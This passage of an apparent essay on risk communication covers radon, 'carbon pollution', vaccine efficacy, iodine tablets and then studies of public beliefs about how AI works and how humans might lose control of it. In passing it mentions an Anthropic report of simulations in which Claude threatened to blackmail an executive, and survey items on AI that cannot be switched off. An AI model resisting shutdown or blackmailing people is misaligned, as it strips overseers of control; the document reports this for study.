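This large difference doesn't show that the booklets failed because of what they said. The Boulder figure comes from only 28 homes. Many of the buyers were well educated, and some worked for IBM, which gave its employees a strong financial reason to test. A sale also involves realtors, contractors and a contract that can require a repair. Doyle and colleagues think the sale itself caused the difference, and they recommend requiring a test whenever a home changes hands. If they are right, correcting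 false beliefs about radon would have helped much less than having someone available to arrange the repair.

In 1988, Congress ordered EPA to revise the guide, partly because a House committee believed that many people were making a different mistake, taking any level below 4 pCi/L to be safe. EPA and CDC had written that such levels carry some risk of lung cancer. They estimated that among 100 people who spent 70 years in homes at 4 pCi/L, radon would kill between 1 and 5. But they had also divided a steadily rising risk into ranges with different advice, and "probably don't test again" is easy to remember as "safe". Not everyone made this mistake, since nearly a third of the Washington households that said they had tried to reduce their radon had started with levels below 4.

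EPA published the second edition of its guide in 1992. Morgan's group had briefed the agency at length on what people believed, and a supporting document listed in EPA's *Radon (Rn)* shows that the agency drew on risk communication research as well as instructions from Congress. EPA says the new guide covers common myths about radon and what to do after testing. EPA's *Radon Myths and Facts*, a web page first posted in 1996, contradicts the belief that a house with radon can't be fixed. It says that thousands of owners have lowered their radon levels for $800 to $2,500, and that radon hasn't stopped people from selling their houses after fixing the problem.

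Those answers address both worries in Morgan's argument. They still don't explain why contamination doesn't last, so readers have to take EPA's word for it. Morgan calls the second edition much improved, but he gives no figures on whether the false belief became less common. If it did, the new guide might not be the reason, because people had also had six more years to hear about neighbors who had fixed their homes.

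### Carbon dioxide as pollution

In the United States, calling carbon dioxide a pollutant had legal consequences. The Clean Air Act allows the EPA to regulate air pollutants, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition, which covers almost any substance that people release into the air. Dryden and colleagues note that the Obama administration later won support for the Clean Power Plan, its plan to cut power plant emissions, by presenting carbon dioxide as an air pollutant. By the mid-2010s, "carbon pollution" had become a common term in debates about climate policy.

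The legal definition of pollution doesn't depend on how long a substance stays in the air, but most people who hear the word probably think of something like smog, so the term is a borrowed category. It leaves out how long carbon dioxide lasts, and it may reinforce the belief, common among respondents to the surveys by Dryden and colleagues, that the gas clears as quickly as smog.

But people blamed climate change on air pollution well before the term became common. In *Got gas?*, Bostrom, Crosman and colleagues compared interviews from different years in which people named causes and remedies without prompting.

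| What people mentioned | Pittsburgh, 1992 (37 people) | Seattle, 2008 (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution as a cause | 85% | 60% |
| Carbon dioxide as a cause | 19% | 35% |
| Controlling air pollution as a remedy | 51% | 9% |

The term can't have created a belief that most of the Pittsburgh group already held in 1992, but it could have revived that belief or slowed its decline. Checking this would require data from after the term had spread. Bostrom and colleagues interviewed another 45 people in Seattle in 2015, but their published summary gives no percentages for that year. The earlier figures are also hard to compare, because they come from different cities and so few people were interviewed that the increase for carbon dioxide could be chance. The drop in the last row is much too large to be chance, though it could partly reflect a difference between the cities.

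There is a good case for the term, because it tells people that carbon dioxide does harm, that someone is responsible for it and that emissions should fall. A defender of fuzzy-trace theory could say that this is the right gist, and that few voters need to know how many centuries the gas lasts. Leaving that out matters mainly to someone deciding whether to act now or later. Politicians never withdrew the term, so the closest thing to a correction has been explaining how carbon dioxide accumulates, for example by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. Those explanations didn't work very well in the experiments.

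### "95 percent effective"

In November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their COVID-19 vaccine was 95 percent effective. The figure came from a trial in which 8 of 18,198 vaccinated people developed COVID-19 a week or more after their second dose, compared with 162 of the 18,325 people who got a placebo. Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk:

efficacy = 1 − (8 ÷ 18,198) ÷ (162 ÷ 18,325) = 1 − 0.00044 ÷ 0.00884 ≈ 0.95.

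The 95 percent figure compares illness in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, but it can easily be misread as meaning that the other 5 percent of vaccinated people get sick. Five percent of the vaccinated group would have been 910 people, and only 8 fell ill. The number of vaccinated people who fall ill depends on how much virus is around and for how long, and the trial had followed people for a median of only about two months after the second dose.

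Someone could also make the opposite mistake and expect almost no vaccinated people to get sick. Suppose a city has a million adults, 900,000 of them vaccinated, and a wave of infection makes 20 percent of the unvaccinated ill. If the vaccine is still 95 percent effective, 1 percent of the vaccinated will get ill. That is 20,000 unvaccinated patients and 9,000 vaccinated ones. Nearly a third of the patients would be vaccinated, even though the vaccine had worked as well as it did in the trial.

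The headline figure also left out what the trial had measured. Researchers counted people who had symptoms and then tested positive, so they could have missed infections without symptoms. They did not measure whether vaccinated people passed on the virus. The trial also could not show how well the vaccine would work a year later or against new variants. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the vaccine in December 2020, it said there was no evidence yet that the vaccine prevented transmission.

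Some officials overstated how well COVID-19 vaccines prevented infection. In March 2021, Rochelle Walensky, then director of the CDC, said that new data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". A CDC spokesperson qualified this within days. In July, President Biden said on television, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." By then there was good evidence that the vaccines prevented many infections, and so some transmission, but they had never prevented all infections, and the Delta variant was spreading.

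That same month, the CDC investigated an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, in which 74 percent of the 469 cases it identified among state residents were in fully vaccinated people. It again recommended that vaccinated people wear masks indoors where the virus was spreading quickly. The 74 percent must have alarmed many people. But nobody can tell from it how well the vaccines were working without knowing how many of the people in town were vaccinated, since the figure would have been 100 percent if all of them had been.

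In September 2021, KFF, an American health research organization, asked adults what they made of the news that some people might need booster shots. About seven in ten unvaccinated adults said it showed that the vaccines were not working as well as promised, while most vaccinated adults said it showed that scientists were still finding ways to improve them. The news may have made unvaccinated people distrust the vaccines, or they may have interpreted it that way because they were already distrustful. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell from 40 percent in November 2020 to 29 percent in December 2021. Americans were also arguing about vaccine mandates, school closures and masks over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from broken promises about vaccines.

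An experiment gives better evidence that overly reassuring messages can damage trust. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People whose description was open about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. The experiment didn't test what happens when people believe a confident claim and then see it fail, which is what many people think happened in 2021. But it suggests that officials had less to gain from simplifying than they may have thought.

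### Iodine tablets

People often call potassium iodide tablets "radiation pills" or "anti-radiation pills". A damaged nuclear reactor can release radioactive iodine, and the thyroid gland, which needs iodine, absorbs it as readily as the ordinary kind. The tablets supply a large dose of ordinary iodine, which fills the gland so that it absorbs very little more for about a day. This can prevent thyroid cancer, especially in children.

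The popular name leaves out nearly all the conditions under which the tablets work. They protect only the thyroid, and only against radioactive iodine. They don't protect against cesium, another common product of reactor accidents, or against radiation from outside the body. The World Health Organization advises taking them less than 24 hours before exposure or up to 2 hours after it begins, and says that starting more than 24 hours afterward may do more harm than good. People who take the name literally might swallow a tablet too early or too late, or feel safe enough to stay where they are when they should take shelter or leave.

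After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Americans more than 4,000 miles away bought so many potassium iodide tablets that at least one manufacturer ran out. In China, shoppers emptied store shelves of iodized salt. A standard adult tablet contains 100 milligrams of iodine. If the salt contained 30 milligrams per kilogram, someone would have to eat more than 3 kilograms of it to get the same dose, which would be far more dangerous than the fallout. The WHO warned that potassium iodide tablets were not "radiation antidotes", and health officials in California told people not to take them.

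Demand for iodine tablets rose again when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on alert. Belgian pharmacies handed out about 30,000 boxes in a single day. The head of a Bulgarian pharmacy association said its members had sold as much iodine in six days as they normally did in a year. Many of the people who got tablets were presumably worried about nuclear weapons. Fallout from a weapon contains radioactive iodine, but the blast, the heat and radiation from outside the body are much greater dangers near the explosion, and the tablets don't protect against any of them.

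These figures may include many people who did not think the tablets would protect them from radiation in general. A parent in Belgium who understood the tablets might well have picked up a box that week because the government offered them free and recommended that families near nuclear plants keep some at home. A Californian who bought some in 2011 may have understood what the tablets do and been wrong only about how much radioactive iodine would cross the Pacific. The Chinese salt buyers also had more than one reason, since some were afraid that fallout would contaminate salt made from seawater.

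Sales would also have risen if everyone had always called the tablets "thyroid tablets", because the crisis gave people a new reason to want them. The records don't include a country that went through the same crisis but used a different name. To fill part of that gap, researchers could randomly give people one of the two names, with otherwise identical instructions, and ask what they would do if officials told them to stay indoors, or whether someone who had taken a tablet could safely go outside. Pharmacists could also ask buyers what they expected the tablets to do, but only a survey that included non-buyers could show whether buyers understood the tablets less well than other people.

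## What surveys show people believe about how AI systems work and fail

Pollsters have often asked Americans about artificial intelligence, but mostly about how they feel. Few researchers have asked how people think it works. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40 percent thought AI would harm society and 67 percent didn't trust the government to regulate it. Someone could hold both views while believing that a chatbot recites prewritten answers, or that it has plans of its own. A writer explaining an AI risk needs to know whether readers hold either of these beliefs.

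### Looking up the answer

The most direct evidence comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. Their report was mainly about attitudes, but they released the data, and the education researcher Punya Mishra analyzed the questions about how AI works. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), Mishra reports that 86 percent of people knew that chatbots write text to answer questions, but far fewer could say how they do it. The table shows the reported answers, with the one counted as correct first in each group.

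| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles" | 39% |
| | "Programmers wrote down rules for how to write" | 33% |
| | "People typed in answers to millions of questions" | 23% |
| What is AI doing when it responds? | "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| | "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
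| | Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |
| What does it mean that AI hallucinates? | It makes things up | 51% |
| | It "creates images in its mind" | 21% |
| | It gets "overwhelmed by too many questions" | 18% |

The shares for the four answers about responding add up to 100 percent, so people apparently couldn't say they didn't know, and some must have guessed. Guessers probably ruled out the human writer, which only 6 percent of people chose. If they chose evenly among the other three answers, guessing could account for as many as 21 points of the 45 percent who chose the database. If they chose evenly among all four, it could account for no more than 6 points. Under these assumptions, somewhere between 24 and 45 percent of people had a reason for choosing the database, and as few as 7 percent may have known the correct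 answer.

Using chatbots didn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the correct answer and 44 percent chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. The belief may last because, like the valve theory of the thermostat, it usually works. A chatbot that predicts words is usually right about well-known facts, as a machine that looked everything up would be. On obscure questions, though, a chatbot may invent an answer where a database with no entry would return nothing. Someone who thinks the chatbot is looking things up might take any answer as proof that a record exists, although the survey doesn't show whether anyone reasons this way.

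The last question tested whether people knew a technical term, so it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. People who have caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the word "hallucination" used for it. The figures do show that people can know about a failure without knowing its cause. Since 51 percent understood the term and only 28 percent chose word prediction, at least 23 percent knew that AI makes things up but gave another explanation of how it answers.

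People mention the lookup belief less often when nobody suggests it. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students explained in their own words why language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce false or strange text. Before a lesson on how developers train these models, the students' answers contained 37 misconceptions, such as that the model searches the web or mistranslates from English to Finnish. Even if each misconception came from a different student, fewer than a quarter of the students expressed one, though they may have known more than the average adult. After the lesson, the answers contained 10 misconceptions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites other studies in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one.

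Some explanations could have encouraged the confusion. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) told readers that language models "use massive databases of existing information to predict and create content". Readers could easily remember the databases and forget the prediction. But people had also been using search engines for over twenty years before most of them tried a chatbot, and these surveys don't separate the two influences.

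Mishra suspects that the lookup belief leads people to trust chatbots too much. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults that spring, 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. This is close to the 45 percent who chose the database, but the two figures come from different respondents, so they can't show whether the people who hold the lookup belief are the ones who trust the answers.

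### Which failures people notice

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about what could go wrong with generative AI. They wrote 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 "failure modes", which are recurring ways that a system, its developers or its users cause harm, from made-up facts to the misuse of personal data. Each participant got one scenario. About half read only what someone was using Waso for, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

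Participants who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of bad answers. Unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8 percent of responses and hallucination in 26.7 percent. Few people mentioned malicious use, how developers collect and use data, or companies' failure to tell users what a system can't do. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures in a chatbot's answers but are often unaware of those that begin when a company designs and releases the system. People who didn't use generative AI raised data collection more often, and one said the technology was built on theft and plagiarism.

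This is weak evidence that people are unaware of the other failures. Participants were asked for only one thing that could go wrong, and someone who imagines cooking for a friend with an allergy will think of nuts rather than whether the developer copied other people's recipes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking about malicious users. The sample was also unusual, since 85 percent of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew survey.

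The answers about consequences reveal more about how people reason. In one scenario, the chatbot Waso says that no African country's name begins with K. In another, it suggests a supposedly nut-free recipe that contains nuts. Li and colleagues class both as failures of commonsense reasoning, but people expected the first to waste time or spread false beliefs and the second to injure someone. They also tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read what went wrong. They seem to have inferred the harm from the task's stakes, without needing any idea of how the chatbot fails.

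That is a sensible way to judge a recipe, but it would be less useful for a harm that depends on how developers trained the system, because nothing in the task would bring that harm to mind. Some evidence of this kind of gap comes from people who know the field. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 students, most of them in computing or data science, to rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias. The students also rated the risk of ten applications, including a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told what might be wrong with them. They were more concerned about the named risks than about the applications. However, the ratings measure worry, so a student could have noticed the possible bias in the hiring platform and judged it minor.

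People with different amounts of experience can also explain the same failure differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated these as errors and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had produced them of its own accord, and became afraid of AI in general. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), however, even people who recognized that chatbots work statistically explained manipulative replies partly in terms of a humanlike mind. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves.

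### What people compare AI to

The largest collection of open answers is in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024, except for four months with technical problems. They asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and the reason for it, and said they were interested in how people were thinking, not in accuracy. Software grouped the 11,790 usable metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 categories.

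Respondents most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8 percent), a computer (7 percent) or a library or encyclopedia (5 percent). Fewer compared it to a genie or fortune-teller (4 percent), a child (4 percent), a friend (2 percent), a god (1 percent) or a thief (0.5 percent).

The search engine and library categories together make up 14 percent, far below the 45 percent who chose the database in the Searchlight survey. As with the ozone hole, more people seem to accept the idea that AI looks up answers when a survey suggests it than bring it up themselves. Some people with this belief were also counted in other categories. One person counted under "tool" compared AI to a calculator with access to the internet.

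A few of the metaphors describe a mechanism. One person said AI was like Google pretending to be human and giving the top answer instead of links. Another said it was a computer predicting the next word with no understanding. Many others describe no mechanism, such as "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer". As with the comparisons for electricity, some of these metaphors may be only figures of speech. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict what AI would do.

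Over the study period, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer, a search engine or a mirror, and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured this shift by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". By this measure, humanlike metaphors increased by 34 percent. Similar automatic scores rose by 41 percent for warmth and fell by 8 percent for competence.

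These changes are large for such a short time, but they are in wording. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it explains things well. The growing use of chatbots could also have changed what people had in mind, since "assistant" is a natural comparison for a product that drafts emails.

The study does offer some support for Mishra's suspicion about trust. When Cheng and colleagues tried to predict trust from the metaphors alone, comparing AI to a library was associated with higher trust, but so was comparing it to a friend, which has nothing to do with looking things up. Age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and the date of the survey together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding all 20 metaphor categories explained only another 3 percent.

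*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 68,000 prompts that people had given to chatbots and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated the systems as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. This fits the rise of "teacher" and "god" among the metaphors. The study doesn't show how people thought the chatbots arrived at their advice, and many of the 52 people who donated their chat histories for a second analysis hadn't realized they were treating chatbots as all-knowing.

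### Which AI people have in mind

Polls about AI disagree partly because respondents are thinking of different things. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while Pew found that 50 percent were more concerned than excited and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That October, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Most had pictured chatbots like ChatGPT, but others had pictured voice assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

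People's answers were more closely related to whether they had considered society as well as themselves. Among those who talked only about effects on individuals, 62 percent said the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31 percent said the benefits were greater and 39 percent disagreed. Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. But people were interviewed after they answered the question, so those who already disliked AI may have brought up society to justify their answer.

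The kind of system matters more when a survey asks how AI works. The belief that programmers wrote down rules is wrong about how a chatbot learns to write, but right about a lot of the older software that companies sell as AI. Searchlight's respondents knew that the question was about writing, and Li and colleagues described Waso to their participants. But Cheng and colleagues asked only about "AI", so a person who called it a tool may have been thinking of a fitness tracker.

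The same problem affects a study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University that compared experts with the public. They surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 AI researchers, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*). Each person read a random selection from 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years and rated how likely, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall each outcome was. An earlier version of the study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), lists the statements, which include that AI "knows everything about me" and "decides about our death".

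The experts generally considered the outcomes more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. But many members of the public expected and feared a loss of human control, which the experts thought highly unlikely. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, while risks counted for much more with the public.

Petrova describes this as a comparison of mental models, but Brauner and colleagues asked people what would happen and whether it would be good, not how it would happen. Two people could give loss of control the same rating even if one imagines a system that resists being switched off and the other imagines officials who can no longer do their jobs without software. They would probably support different precautions. The ratings also date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they are a poor guide to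 what either group believes now.

### Interviews that nobody has done

*Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) recommends interviews based on an expert model. Such interviews could show which of these things people imagine, but no one appears to have published any about how people might lose control of AI systems.

The nearest equivalent is a study by the FrameWorks Institute (2021), a nonprofit that researches how to communicate about social issues. In October 2020, its researchers interviewed 25 people across the United States by video and compared their answers with an account of the subject that FrameWorks had drawn from the literature and interviews with 11 researchers and advocates. That account covers the social effects of AI, especially in policing, child welfare and health care, but not loss of control. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*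 (O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues, 2021) reports that people tend either to see AI as virtuous or to assume that it is competing with humans and working toward a takeover. The MacArthur Foundation, which supported the work, adds that many people don't fully understand what predictive algorithms are or how they work.

Some Americans were therefore talking about an AI takeover two years before ChatGPT. Some of the metaphors hint at the same idea. Two percent of people compared AI to a living thing that grows, possibly beyond human control, and one person compared it to a tame wolf. But none of this shows what people think would cause a takeover. They might expect an AI to develop a will of its own, a criminal to seize control of it, or a company to give it a badly chosen goal.

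Other studies of loss of control have measured concern. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people how much they agreed with statements of concern about loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University book talk in March 2026 how large the risk from advanced AI was, how confident they were and how high a priority it should be. A person could change all three answers during the evening without changing their idea of how the harm would happen.

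Without the interviews, nobody can say which steps in the experts' account people are missing, or which beliefs they hold that no expert would think to ask about. Researchers also can't write a good confirmatory questionnaire, so they have no reliable figures for how many people hold any particular mistaken belief about loss of control. If people gave a wrong answer after reading a leaflet on the subject, researchers would have no earlier data to suggest whether those people already believed it before reading it.

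### Deciding what counts as a wrong answer

Anyone who tried to do these interviews would have trouble drawing the expert model, because AI researchers disagree about central parts of the argument that people could lose control of AI, whereas physicists agree about the half-life of radon. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves), 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it.

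Learning about safety research may have changed some experts' minds, or those already worried may have been more likely to read it. Either way, if an interviewee says that someone could just pull the plug, some experts would call that a mistake and others would call it reasonable. Researchers could draw the steps that experts accept, mark the disputed ones, and record which side of the dispute a person's answer resembles without scoring it as right or wrong. That would leave fewer errors to count, and the disputed steps matter most to the argument.

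Experts can disagree even about ordinary failures. Li and colleagues showed each of their 24 scenarios to four specialists. For three scenarios, at least two of the four rejected the failure mode the scenario was supposed to illustrate. One specialist doubted that any use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as "unanticipated".

The systems also change. In the same month as the Searchlight survey, the Pew Research Center found that 65 percent of American adults at least sometimes saw AI summaries in their search results. Many chatbots also search the web before they write. Someone who has seen this and says that a chatbot looks things up is partly right, although it isn't retrieving an exact answer from a database. In Searchlight's question about learning, "People typed in answers to millions of questions" is a poor description of how a chatbot learns to write, but it is also partly right,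 because companies pay people to write and grade sample answers.

Even the correct answers to survey questions can be simplifications. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reported an experiment that included a short quiz on how language models work. One answer option was that they generate text "by repeatedly predicting the next most likely word". Another question distinguished between always choosing the most probable word and choosing among several likely ones. Chatbots commonly choose among several, so a well-informed person could object to the wording of the quoted answer.

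The 72 percent counted as wrong about what AI does when it responds were therefore judged against one answer, for one kind of system, in August 2025. The 27 percent who chose the script or the human writer were wrong about ChatGPT and its competitors by any standard, though some customer service chatbots do use scripts. The 45 percent who chose the database are harder to judge. Researchers could have learned more by asking whether a chatbot can cite a court case that never existed. It can, with or without a web search, but someone who thinks every answer comes from a database would have reason to say no.

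## Experiments on how AI is described to the public

A survey can show that 45 percent of people think a chatbot looks up its answers, but not whether an explanation gave them that idea. Since 2024, several teams have randomly assigned people to different descriptions of AI and compared their answers. Most of these experiments measured opinions, and only a few tested whether people could predict what an AI system would do.

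### Human-like wording

Many critics think writers mislead the public when they say that AI "thinks", "understands" or "decides". The linguist Emily Bender has objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot perceives things. Others argue that such language makes people overestimate AI, and so fear for their jobs or trust it with decisions it shouldn't make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that describing AI this way can hide the human decisions behind a system.

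Betty Li Hou and colleagues noticed that these arguments mostly take the effect on readers for granted. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they collected 900 responses from Americans without a computer science background between January and May 2026. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch on Netflix or buy on Amazon. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content. In one version, language models behaved in surprising ways and nobody fully understood "how they think and make the decisions they do". In the other, the models exhibited surprising patterns and nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

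A fifth group read unedited warnings about AI. These came from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

Everyone answered five groups of questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by how much each was to blame when AI caused harm, and said whether they agreed that humans might lose control of AI. They also said whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how much safety testing could achieve, and whether AI was good for society. The researchers removed people who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815, including 97 who had read the warnings.

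To judge whether the wording mattered, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the results:

BF₀₁ = probability of the results if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the results if it has one.

A Bayes factor of 7 means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. The researchers treated values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. When they combined the data for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence for no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.8. The table gives average scores on three of the measures, each on a five-point scale.

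| What people read | Concern about losing control, before and after | Confidence in safety testing, before and after | Positive view of AI's effect on society, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17, 2.88 | 2.14, 2.32 | 2.20, 2.33 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23, 2.81 | 2.07, 2.34 | 1.84, 1.97 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19, 2.44 | 2.22, 2.38 | 2.13, 2.23 |
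| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18, 2.49 | 2.33, 2.46 | 2.05, 2.09 |
| Warnings about AI | 3.21, 3.07 | 2.17, 1.85 | 2.25, 1.85 |

People who read the warnings became less confident in safety testing (the results were 37 times as likely if there was a real change as if there was none) and much less positive about AI's effect on society (147,324 times as likely). Their views on how much to blame users or developers, and on whether AI would replace workers overall, didn't noticeably change.

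The figures on losing control are harder to interpret because the questions changed. Before reading, people considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterward the statements were stronger, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, so agreement fell in every group. It fell least among people who had read the warnings. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the result was inconclusive. But these readers ended up more concerned than any other group, so the warnings may well have had an effect here too. People who had read about recommendation systems were less concerned afterward than those who had read about language models, perhaps because it is easier to imagine switching off something that suggests films.

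### What the wording experiment leaves open

The experiment makes a large immediate effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The Bayes factors depend on how large the researchers assumed any effect would be. When they assumed it would usually be within half a point on the five-point scales, 7 of the 13 measures favored no effect for language models and 10 did for recommendation systems. When they assumed effects half as large, only 2 measures favored no effect for language models and 3 for recommendation systems, and the rest were inconclusive. Concern about losing control, the measure of most interest here, was inconclusive for language models even on the original assumption.

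The critics can also reply that nobody forms an idea of AI from one reading. Hou and colleagues accept that the effect could build up over years, and that even a small effect could matter across a whole population. Their participants had presumably encountered plenty of human-like language already, since 89 percent had used a chatbot. If that language had shaped their ideas, a few plainly worded pages might not undo it. This reply is fair, but it also implies that replacing every "thinks" with "processes" in a single leaflet would achieve little.

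The researchers list other limits. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English, and people on Prolific, the website where they signed up, are not typical of the country in age or education. The comprehension test may also have affected the results, because it removed the people who had most trouble with the articles, and they might have been the ones most easily misled by the wording.

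Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot. Those who had read the warnings used more human-like language. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Companion, tool or machine

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen and colleagues, examined what people thought was going on inside an AI system, which Hou's questions did not cover. In November 2024, Chen and colleagues showed 470 Americans one of three short videos, or none. The videos had the same introduction and conclusion, but one explained how language models produce text, another described tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a seven-point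 scale, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions that the video hadn't stated. Misgeneralizations arise this way, although philosophers would dispute which of these conclusions are wrong. People who had seen the machine or tool video gave about the same ratings as people who had seen no video. Yet people who had watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47).

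This doesn't contradict Hou's result, because Hou and colleagues changed only the wording, while the companion video gave people different information about what language models are. The two teams also asked about different things.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behavior. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was often wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. In one answer, it said that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was banned. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but people agreed with Theta about 75 percent of the time whichever video they had seen. When Theta contradicted itself, the machine video lowered agreement somewhat, to 57 percent of those answers, compared with 62 percent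 for participants as a whole.

The first experiment also offers little support for the idea that seeing AI as human-like makes people trust it more. Participants who watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than those who watched the tool video.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Another common criticism is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. All three took place in the United States, and one also included people in Britain. Each person read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to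 rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't make people rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

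One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few effects were likely to appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

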